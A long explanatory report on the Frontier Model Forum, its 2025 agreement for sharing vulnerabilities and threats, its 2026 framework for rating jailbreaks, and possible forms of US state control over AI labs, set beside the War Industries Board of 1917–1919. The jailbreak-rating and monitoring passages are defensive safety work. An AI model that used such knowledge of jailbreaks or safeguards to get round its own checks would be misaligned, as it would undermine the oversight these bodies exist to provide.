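# What happens to the Frontier Model Forum and other industry safety bodies if AI labs come under state control

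## The Frontier Model Forum and what its members use it for

The Frontier Model Forum is a US non-profit through which rival AI companies compare their safety practices and share confidential warnings about their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Many hazardous industries have a similar industry safety body, which competing firms run or fund so that they can compare, share or set safety practices. Trade associations instead represent an industry's firms and bargain with government for them, although many organizations have done both jobs.

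An industry safety body needs separate firms that can choose to belong to it. Governments have sometimes taken that choice away. The US government ran the country's railroads from the end of 1917 until 1920, and Britain took its coal mines into public ownership in 1947. Both industries already had their own associations. A government could do the same to the AI labs, the companies or divisions of companies that develop the most capable models. It might take state control, which means directing what a lab does, whether or not it owns the lab. It might nationalize the labs, which transfers ownership, or merge the staff, computers and models of several labs into one national program. How the Forum would fare in any of these cases depends largely on what its members get from it now.

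### Legal form, money and membership

According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), the four founders wanted the Forum to promote safety research and independent evaluations and to generate best practices, and they invited other companies to join. They set it up as a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which also covers chambers of commerce and most trade associations. Such a league serves the common interest of its members and pays no federal income tax on their dues. Unlike a charity, it may lobby without limit, but the Forum states in its published description of its governance that it does not lobby.

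Chris Meserole leads the organization as executive director, and an operating board of member representatives oversees him. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each company. Four of the six have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles, and judging by their titles, none runs a research team. Members' fees fund the organization entirely. Its operating revenue was about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, a very small amount for companies of this size. Programs accounted for between 55 and 61 percent of spending.

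The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out three requirements for joining. A firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, which means publicly acknowledging that such models carry public-safety risks, publishing its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, running reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and supporting outside research. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and funding it for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. It deliberately made this definition broad so that firms slightly behind the leader would qualify.

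None of these published tests requires a member to be privately owned, so a state-owned lab could in principle pass all three. Disclosure would probably be the hardest, since a lab working under military secrecy could not easily publish its guidelines for managing risk.

As far as public documents show, the Forum still had six members in December 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of news and reports, showed no new member after Amazon and Meta as of September 2026. Elon Musk's xAI is the most obvious absentee. Meta's position is slightly uncertain. When the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks late in 2026, executives from the other five companies endorsed it and nobody from Meta did. This is weak evidence, and there is no report that Meta has left. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards a little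 earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

### Five functions

The Forum describes its work under three mandates: best practices, the science of AI safety, and information-sharing. To judge what would survive a change of ownership, it helps to split the work into five functions, which depend on the members in different ways: comparing practices, sharing confidential warnings, paying for outside research, publishing methods, and giving governments a shared point of contact.

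Members compare practices mostly in working groups. The biology group held bi-monthly meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies, which led to a proposal for sorting safety test results into those fit for the public, those fit only for trusted experts and those that should stay private. The fullest result of these comparisons is a series of technical reports on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which labs set out which model capabilities they would treat as dangerous, how they will test for them, and what safeguards they will add if they find them. The Forum published four reports between April and August 2025, on capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments, and a fifth on advanced cyber risks in February 2026. Members get to see how their rivals decide that a model is too risky to release, which they could not easily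 find out alone. The reports are guidance, and the Forum has described no penalty for members that ignore them.

The Forum funds outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pot that the four founding companies set up in late 2023 with philanthropic donors (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn). A first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One product of the fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions combining text and images that the research group SecureBio uses to measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over management. Because the grantees and some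 of the donors are outside the labs, the fund depends less on who owns the labs than the Forum's other activities do. More than $10 million has already been allocated, so little is left for new grants.

For the publishing of methods, the best example is the jailbreak rating system. A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting a model past its safeguards, and labs have lacked a common way of telling a serious one from a nuisance. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the aim is that two organizations looking at the same jailbreak should reach the same verdict, so that teams fix the dangerous ones first. Assessors score four things:

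- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do;
- capability scope, or how many kinds of attack it opens up;
- ease of deployment;
- ease of discovery.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that each factor gets a score from zero to three, and the scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain affects the rating most. If a jailbroken model will help flood a website with traffic, the gain is zero however easy the jailbreak is, because attackers can already buy that service on the black market. A three means the model performs about as well for the attacker as it would without safeguards. Because a capability that is rare today may be ordinary in two years, a rating given in 2026 won't mean the same thing in 2028.

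Version 1.0 is provisional. The Forum opened it to public comment until December 21, 2026, and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Tom's Hardware noted that version 1.0 closely resembles a scheme Anthropic proposed in July 2026, but could not confirm that it was based on Anthropic's. If it was, then part of the Forum's role is to spread one member's method to the other five.

The last of the five functions, and the only one that requires a government to take part, is to give governments a joint contact. On June 4, 2026, the Forum testified before a House Homeland Security subcommittee at a hearing on "The AI Security Landscape". Federal disclosure law does not treat testimony before a committee as a lobbying contact, so this is consistent with the no-lobbying rule. The Forum has also sent written comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency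 for technical standards, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office within that agency that tests AI models. An official who wants to know how the leading labs test for biological risk can ask the Forum before asking six labs separately.

### The information-sharing agreement of March 2025

Of the Forum's functions, sharing confidential warnings took the longest to build and would be the hardest for a public body or a university to take over. In its first two years, the Forum could do little more than tell researchers at one company about something another was publishing, such as a set of jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. Meanwhile, its staff spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what rivals could safely tell each other. All the members signed the resulting agreement, which the Forum announced in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind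 Information-Sharing Agreement*.

It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (the planting of corrupt examples in a model's training data).
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including who is behind them and how they go about it.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, for instance help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously.

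Only member firms may receive any of this information. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses for it, including detecting threats, improving safeguards, designing evaluations, planning for incidents and doing safety research. Each use must serve safety or security.

If testers at one member find a prompt that strips the safeguards from several companies' models, the company may share it confidentially with the other five, because the flaw falls under the first category. The other members may patch their own models, write a test for the flaw, or generate training data that closes the gap. They may not use the information for unrelated product improvements or share it with a firm outside the Forum. The rules are this narrow partly to protect trade secrets and partly to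 keep the exchange within antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

The agreement allows members to share information but does not require them to, so a company that finds an embarrassing weakness in its own model can keep quiet about it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged information of the kinds covered, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It added that the exchange had helped members develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It gave no count of warnings, no worked example and no account of a danger averted. Some of that reticence is unavoidable, since a detailed list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. A simple count of warnings would not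 carry that risk, and without one, outsiders can tell that the channel works but not whether it matters much.

The copying of models fits the agreement less easily. In February 2026 the Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation, the practice of putting huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and training one's own on the answers. American labs have complained about this for some time; OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing it. A company that collects answers through disguised accounts could plausibly count as a threat under the agreement, because its access is unauthorized. But the harm falls mainly on the company whose product is copied, and protecting a commercial lead is not one of the nine permitted uses. Members would have to argue that copies without safeguards are a public danger, which is reasonable but also serves their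 commercial interests. The Forum's February update and May brief do not mention copying among the things members have shared.

Governments are not on the list of recipients either. The Forum has said since its founding that it wants channels to them, but in a May 2026 brief it still described this as something to explore. The brief distinguished information-sharing, which is continuous, voluntary and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority of a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum recommended keeping the two separate. Companies would tell their rivals less if disclosing a flaw to them could trigger a duty to report it or lead to a penalty.

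The agreement looks most exposed to state control here, because it relies on recipients of a warning having no power to punish the company that sent it. If a government owned one of the six members, a confidential warning to that member might also reach the regulator's colleagues, and the other five would have to consider that before sending one.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

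Three of the Forum's founders now want a second body with a different job. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an American organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By then the heads of all three labs had published their own plans. They agreed on independent testing before release and on a single body to set standards, but disagreed about how much power Washington should have over it, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

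Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a safety body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the labs first wanted federal supervision but gave up on it for the time being when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have also considered having it test models in-house.

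The Forum helps its members compare their practices. The Authority would go much further by telling them what they should do and having somebody check that they do it. It would start with three companies, while the Forum has six, and nobody has yet said what it could do to a lab that failed the check.

The model for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA has real power because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to it, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and hears appeals against its decisions. A body with neither compulsory membership nor government supervision would be only a voluntary club with its own rules. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of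 forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who gets to write the rules.

The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch had been confirmed as of December 2026. Other industry efforts are also emerging in the same area. Six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* highlights a clause under which they will meet regularly to set standards. The six include xAI and Nvidia, which are not Forum members, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which are.

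### Divisions and volunteers

The effect of state control on the Frontier Model Forum would depend partly on how its members are structured. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the lab and the company are more or less the same thing. At Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the lab is one division of a very large company that also sells advertising, software, cloud computing or groceries. A government that wanted these companies' AI models would have little reason to take their other businesses. It could seize or direct the lab and leave the parent company in private hands.

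The Forum's documents do not settle who would hold Google's seat if a state took over Google DeepMind but not its parent. The membership page lists Google as the member, while the May 2026 brief lists Google DeepMind, which also supplies the board member. This difference is clerical as long as one company owns both. After such a takeover, the parent might keep the membership but lose the capability that qualified it, while the lab kept the capability and answered to a minister.

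Membership is also voluntary, and no law requires the Forum to exist. A government that controlled a lab could end its membership by telling it to stop attending, without passing any legislation about the Forum. The membership rules describe only one formal tie, a commitment to pay for at least three years. If that term bound the four founders from July 2023, it ran out in July 2026, and for Amazon and Meta it would end in May 2027.

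## Forms of state control over AI labs and how far they have gone

By early December 2026 the US government had not nationalized any AI lab. It had signed a voluntary safety accord with several labs, threatened to use emergency powers against one, restricted that company's exports, and intermittently discussed taking shares. The effect of such measures on the Forum would depend on who makes a lab's decisions and whether the labs still compete. Labs that no longer competed would have little need for an outside body to pass warnings between them.

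Government involvement can take six forms, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Form | Who decides what the lab does | Do the labs stay rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | The lab; officials can only persuade or embarrass it | Yes |
| Licensing of models | The lab builds, and an agency decides what it may release | Yes |
| Minority shareholding | The lab's own board, perhaps with a government voice | Yes, though the state may hold shares in several of them |
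| Compulsory orders to a private firm | The government on whatever the order covers, managers on the rest | Yes |
| State ownership of separate labs | Ministers, or directors they appoint | Only as far as the owner allows |
| One merged national program | The head of the program, who answers to the government | No |

The order is only rough, since an agency that can block a release has far more power over a lab than a shareholder with 5 percent and no board seat. If state control means being able to direct a lab, neither a voluntary accord nor a small shareholding qualifies. Both still matter because they give officials regular contact with the labs and a basis for further involvement later.

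### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use from that day in place of "artificial intelligence".) The accord runs to two pages, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

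- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks that this monitoring works;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks it independently;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Each layer reports upwards inside the company, with the auditor's findings going to the board's committee, and nobody in government gains the power to order a change. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. Gold and Talcott (2026) raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, published just before the accord's release. Trump's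 answer, reported in News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026), is that companies should police themselves and that prosecutors will deal with those that "do bad things". Such criminal law applies to everyone and only after the harm, so it gives the government no say in how a lab trains its next model.

A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is now following up on the accord. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability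 of models. The Forum's members already cover much of this among themselves.

The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on December 3. CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put their controls in place. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee by then. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

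This is still the weakest form on the scale, and the labs remain as free and as competitive as they were in August. (The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would involve the government even less, at least at first.) But at the December meeting, the companies and the officials jointly repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography pose no immediate and widespread threat. The Forum might have expected to do this itself, since joint contact between the government and the leading labs is the last of its five functions. The White House runs this contact instead, and Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, have no part in it.

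### Licensing, and what Congress might do

Under licensing, a company needs an agency's permission to release a model or, in stricter versions, to train one. The US had no such system for AI models in early December 2026, though it does license some AI chip sales. Under a rule published in January, the Commerce Department approves sales of certain AI chips to China case by case, and sellers must give a share of the proceeds to the US government.

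Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the rules, has drafted a bill that would come close to licensing for the most dangerous models. According to *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), regulators would block a release if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman goes too far in reading this as permission to kill up to 50 people, since a threshold for blocking a model in advance does not excuse harm done by models below it, and injured people could presumably still sue. His objection is stronger if he means that the company alone would decide whether to release a model below the threshold.

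Licensing would leave the Forum's members independent and would probably give them more to discuss, because they would all face the same examiner. It is unclear whether Congress will pass a licensing law. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) reports that Trump's party lost both the House and the Senate in the November midterms, so a new majority takes over in January 2027. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and he told TIME (2026) in September that regulation could put the companies out of business.

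### Shares in AI companies

People on both sides of this debate cite the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as the precedent. In August 2025 Trump announced that Intel had agreed to give the government 10 percent, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) valued at roughly $10 billion. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* gives the terms as $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the common stock, with no seat on the board. The government also promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But it gained the right to buy a further 5 percent at a fixed price if Intel ever gave up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, and that right could discourage Intel from making a decision the government disliked.

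Trump began to talk about doing the same with AI labs in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported him saying that the government might take equity in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI so that the public would share in the gains. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pressed the idea on the administration over the previous year, and its supporters in the industry had in mind stakes of 1 to 5 percent. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes an estimate of $42.6 billion for that stake, based on the company's March valuation. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run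 fund. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

In the TIME interview of September 28, Trump said he would not nationalize the frontier labs. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the journalists then asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Nothing made public by early December suggests that a deal had followed. In June, the Miami Herald reported that it was unclear how the government would acquire the stock, though it had already invested in nearly a dozen companies since Trump's return to office.

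A 5 percent stake without a board seat would leave OpenAI's directors in charge and OpenAI competing with other labs. It would change the government's interests more than the lab's. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion, which would give Washington a financial reason to help the company grow. The government would then lose money whenever a safety problem delayed a product from a company it also oversees. Altman's fund would at least spread this conflict of interest evenly across the labs. If the government held shares only in OpenAI, the Forum's other members might question the government's neutrality, though such shares would not entitle it to see confidential warnings.

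NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* notes that the labs depend on the federal government for logistical and regulatory support, which makes it risky for them to resist openly. Nvidia's experience in November 2026 suggests that formal powers may not show the full extent of government influence. Its board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged misconduct and reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly under heavy lobbying from the White House. Trump said afterwards that he had felt very strongly about it. The government owned no shares in Nvidia and had issued no order. If the allegation is true, informal pressure achieved more at Nvidia than the government's stake in Intel would have allowed.

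### Orders, threats and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

State control properly begins with compulsory orders, and the US came closest to them early in 2026. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model, Claude, under a contract and wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept defense orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders. He reportedly suggested that the law would let him take the technology on whatever terms the department wanted.

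The act probably does not reach that far. Under the Commerce Department's rules for these orders, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without its limits. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same model and rejecting only a condition on its use. No court has had to choose between these arguments, because the Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. An order or sanction against one lab does not end competition between labs, and may well send business to a rival.

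Pressure on Anthropic grew again in June, when the Commerce Department imposed sweeping export controls on it. Axios (2026) observed that the controls and the Pentagon's label together amounted to treatment the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Asked whether he saw the company as a threat to national security, Trump replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." Wichita Liberty's *Trump on Power, Iran, and AI* reports that in the same interview he was open to using the Defense Production Act on AI. Yet on September 27 he had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the next day he told TIME how much he had liked him.

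In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No president is publicly known to have used the act to tell a lab what to build or whom to supply.

Under such an order, a Forum member that had to deliver a model by a certain date could keep its seat in the working groups and the release reviews that membership requires, but it might lose the power to act on what the reviews found. The other members would have no say, and might not know about the order if it was secret.

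### The argument over public ownership

State ownership of separate labs and a merged national program both remain hypothetical in the United States. A government that owned several labs could leave each with its own managers and let them compete for staff, computing power and prestige, so a body like the Forum might still be useful to them. A merged program would make the labs departments of a single organization. Some people expect a merged program, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted in 2024 that the US government would end up running its own project to build artificial general intelligence.

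The public debate has mostly been about whether the state should own the labs. Ackerman's case for ownership, published at the end of October, is based on distrust. He argues that a handful of very rich men control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Because outsiders cannot see into the labs, he says, they cannot tell whether staff who warn of human extinction are describing a real danger or inflating the companies' value before they sell shares to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders's argument starts with the money. He wants a one-time 50 percent tax on the top AI companies, paid in stock, so that the public would own half of each.

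Sanders's plan is hard to place on the scale. Half the shares is far more than the minority stake Altman has in mind, and normally enough to block any decision shareholders vote on. But the government's control would depend on whether the shares carried votes and who cast them. If one federal official voted the shares, that person would have a say in running OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors, and the labs might not stay rivals for long. If the shares carried no votes, the public would get dividends and the present managers would carry on as before.

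In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "soft" nationalization, in which he includes equity stakes and profit-sharing, and "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership, for the same reason. He argues that competition is how an industry discovers which ideas work. If the government owns part of the industry, he says, officials will have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and the field will stagnate. He also sees a threat to free speech, and prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations.

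That puts very different arrangements under one name. A passive 5 percent stake leaves managers to choose their own research, so the argument about discovery applies only weakly to it, and the conflict of interest in Washington is the better objection. Thierer's point is much stronger against full ownership, and strongest against a merger, because one owner could close down a line of safety research along with everything else. Masnick, in Techdirt, also worries that a stake of any size could leave the public with the loss if AI companies fall in value.

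Ackerman's complaint that outsiders can't see into the labs is fair, but compulsory inspection would address it without a change of owner. The case for state ownership depends on the further claim that a government would run the labs more carefully than their founders do. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use a model, while the company wanted to keep the limits. A different administration might take the opposite side.

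## The War Industries Board and its industry committees, 1917–1919

During the First World War the US government directed much of American industry without owning it, and private firms went on competing with each other. The War Industries Board, which ran from July 1917 to December 1918, decided which orders factories should fill first, shared out scarce materials and arranged prices. It dealt with almost everything except food and fuel, which had their own agencies. On the scale of control over AI labs, this arrangement belongs with compulsory orders to private firms, although the Board nearly always sought agreement first.

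Officials knew little about what factories could make, so they relied on committees from each industry to tell them. Four months after the US entered the war, Congress made it a crime for businessmen to steer government purchases towards their own firms, and by the end of 1917 the committees had left the government. They soon re-formed as private bodies, often with the same members, and at least one outlived the Board.

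### Advice from the sellers

When the US entered the war in April 1917, it had no agency for managing industry. Congress had authorized the Council of National Defense, a group of six cabinet secretaries, in August 1916 to study how prepared the country was, but by law the council could only investigate and make recommendations. Seven private citizens advised it, including Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier who took charge of raw materials, and Julius Rosenwald, head of the mail-order firm Sears, Roebuck, who took charge of supplies.

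Baruch, Rosenwald and the other advisers asked leading businessmen in each trade to form committees. The War Department's *A Handbook of Economic Agencies of the War of 1917* (1919) puts the number at more than 150. The members served without pay and had four jobs: they told the government what their industry could produce, helped speed up deliveries, negotiated prices, and distributed orders and awarded contracts. Any trade association might do the first two for a government at war, but the other two let a mill owner help decide which mills got the army's business, and at what price.

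The arrangement did get the government some cheap materials. *Government Control over Prices* (Garrett, Lubin and Stewart 1920), the official history, reports that in March 1917 Baruch's committee arranged to buy 45 million pounds of copper at less than 17 cents a pound, when the market price was 35 cents. Soon afterwards it got 500,000 tons of steel for about a third less than the market price. The savings were probably smaller than they look, because war orders from Europe had pushed market prices extraordinarily high, and the history came from two of the wartime agencies.

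Rosenwald's committee also persuaded the War Department to stop advertising for bids on large orders. Middlemen had been using the advertisements to buy options on the goods and then sell them to the government at a higher price. Buying directly from manufacturers stopped this, but it removed the main public check on whether a committee was favoring its own members.

### The Lever Act and the war service committees

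The government saw the problem before Congress acted. When the council set up the War Industries Board on July 28, 1917, it announced a "total disassociation of the industrial committees from the actual arrangement of purchases". The committees could still advise, but only officials without an interest in the industry were to do the buying.

Thirteen days later the Lever Act became law. It was mainly about food and fuel, but in section 3 the U.S. Congress (1917) laid down a conflict-of-interest rule that covered federal contracts of every kind. The rule applied to anyone acting for the government, whether or not they were paid and even if they only gave advice. Such a person:

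- could not try to persuade an official to sign a contract that would benefit them, their firm or a company in which they held shares;
- could not recommend such a contract, or let their committee recommend it, without first disclosing their interest in full and in writing;
- could not take part in awarding it.

A willful violation carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

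Members could still make recommendations once they had disclosed their interests, but a steelmaker on the steel committee had an interest in nearly everything it discussed. He would have had to file disclosures constantly, and he risked prison if a prosecutor thought his advice amounted to persuasion. Many members resigned, and on December 7, 1917, the council announced that it was dissolving the committees.

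The War Department calls the resulting change "only nominal", because the Board re-created some of the committees inside its own organization and the industries re-created others for themselves. The US Chamber of Commerce, a national federation of business groups, organized the private ones, called war service committees, and asked each industry to choose its own representatives. The accountants' committee kept its chairman, members and functions, but was no longer a committee of the council. The makers of advertising novelties formed a committee in February 1918 at the Chamber's request, and one of its tasks was to help firms win government contracts, which a government adviser with shares in those firms could have gone to prison for doing.

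The change was more than nominal in one respect. Even if the same people sat on the committees, they now openly represented the sellers, and the government had to find its own people to act for the buyer. Those people worked in the Board's commodity sections, each of which covered one product or a group of related products, such as boots and shoes, pig iron or rubber. Garrett and colleagues reproduce the Board's organization at the armistice in November 1918, when it had a little over 60 commodity sections, along with others for legal work, statistics and similar functions. They say only that there were "hundreds" of war service committees. The appendix listing the committees and their members in *American industry in the war*, the Board's final report (Baruch, 1921), is 15 pages long.

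The government's section chiefs were not as separate from industry as the law implied, because in peacetime they were the presidents and managers of large firms. They were known as dollar-a-year men, after their token salary. Section 3 applied to them too, so they could not legally steer contracts to their own companies. But they knew the industry representatives they dealt with, and they would return to their trades when the war ended.

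### How a section and its committee settled an order

Suppose that the Army expected to need a million pairs of leather gloves. By the last months of the war, the order was supposed to go through these steps:

1. An Army representative took the estimate to the Board's requirements division, which met each morning. Staff read the estimates aloud to representatives of the Navy, the merchant shipbuilding program, the Allies, the Red Cross and other large buyers. They discussed whether there was a shortage, but didn't approve or reject anything.
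2. The division sent the estimate to the chief of the gloves section. His section included officials from every agency that bought gloves, so they could see what the others wanted. He got information about output, materials and costs from the industry through its war service committee.
3. The chief reported back on whether the industry could meet the need and how, and recommended a plan for buying the gloves.
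4. When the Army was ready to buy, it asked for clearance. No department could begin negotiating for goods on the Board's shortage list without it.
5. If there weren't enough gloves or leather, the Board gave some orders priority over others, and the chief divided the supply between the military, the Allies and civilians.
6. The chief and the industry often agreed on a price informally. For the most important materials, a separate price-fixing committee, which President Woodrow Wilson set up in March 1918, made the decision. Its members included officials from the trade, tariff and fuel agencies and a representative of labor, but nobody from the industry concerned.

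The fifth step gave the Board most of its power. Benjamin Beede notes in 1914-1918-online that a manufacturer who would not cooperate could lose access to the materials he needed for his other products. The Board could get suppliers to serve a factory last instead of seizing it.

In practice, departments often did not know what they needed until they needed it immediately, so they skipped the estimate and went straight to clearance. The Board handled about 29,000 clearances during the war but only about 5,000 numbered estimates. By mid-1918 hundreds of requests were coming in each morning, and the committee that was supposed to examine them could do little more than read them out. The Board abolished the committee in July and let an office pass the requests directly to the sections. It granted about 95 percent of them and refused the rest. The Board therefore seems to have spent most of its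 effort deciding when and where to fill orders rather than whether to fill them.

Some industries did more than give advice. The Fuel Administration, a separate agency, had required large fuel-oil companies to hold licenses since January 1918. But when crude oil prices kept rising, the companies agreed among themselves in August to hold prices at the market level and to limit the premiums that small refiners paid on top. Garrett and colleagues say the government left administration of this agreement "entirely in the hands of the trade". Local and national committees settled disputes, and a company could appeal to Washington only after trying everything else. In peacetime, rival companies that fixed prices together like this would have faced an antitrust case.

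### Steel, September 1917

The steel industry's price agreement predates most of this system and is the clearest example of how much a powerful industry could get from the government. Three companies, U.S. Steel, Bethlehem and Midvale, made close to two-thirds of the country's steel. Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, also led the industry's trade association, the American Iron and Steel Institute. *The Steel Industry and Price-Fixing During World War I* (Cuff and Urofsky, 1970) describes him as speaking, in practice, for the whole industry, though smaller companies sometimes rebelled.

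By July 1917 steel cost more than four times as much as it had before the war in Europe. In May, Wilson had discussed proposing a price and requiring any company that refused it to do so in writing, so that he could appeal to the public. His secretary of war, Newton Baker, told him that neither Congress nor the public would accept outright federal control of the industry.

An apparent agreement that summer soon broke down. In an August 6 letter, *Josephus Daniels to Woodrow Wilson* (Daniels, 1917), the navy secretary complained that the institute's committee had accepted government control of its output and the same prices for the Allies as for the US, but now claimed it hadn't understood the deal that way. One company was quoting Britain 8 cents a pound for ship plate when the US was paying 2.9 cents. Alva Dinkey, the head of Midvale, argued that only U.S. Steel had costs low enough to offer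 everyone the same price.

The Federal Trade Commission's minutes (1917) record that Wilson telephoned on September 7 to ask when its figures on the cost of making steel would be ready. Meanwhile, three of the Board's experts recommended setting a separate price for each stage of production, because many firms carried out only one stage and each needed to make a profit. They accepted that a company that did everything from mining ore to rolling plates would then collect a profit at every stage. On September 18 the Board adopted this approach. It also agreed that if the steel companies would not cooperate, it would take steps to assume control of their plants.

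Sixty-five steel executives met the Board in Washington on the morning of September 21. The Board asked what prices they considered proper and adjourned until four that afternoon so they could discuss it. Gary returned with recommendations from committees on ore, coke (the fuel for blast furnaces) and pig iron (the raw iron from which mills make steel). The ore producers asked to keep their existing price of $5.05 a ton. The coke committee wanted $6.50, but Gary and Charles Schwab of Bethlehem said $6 was enough. The pig iron committee asked for $35 a ton, which it said would let 90 percent of furnaces make a profit, though it thought $30 would be fair if coke cost $6.

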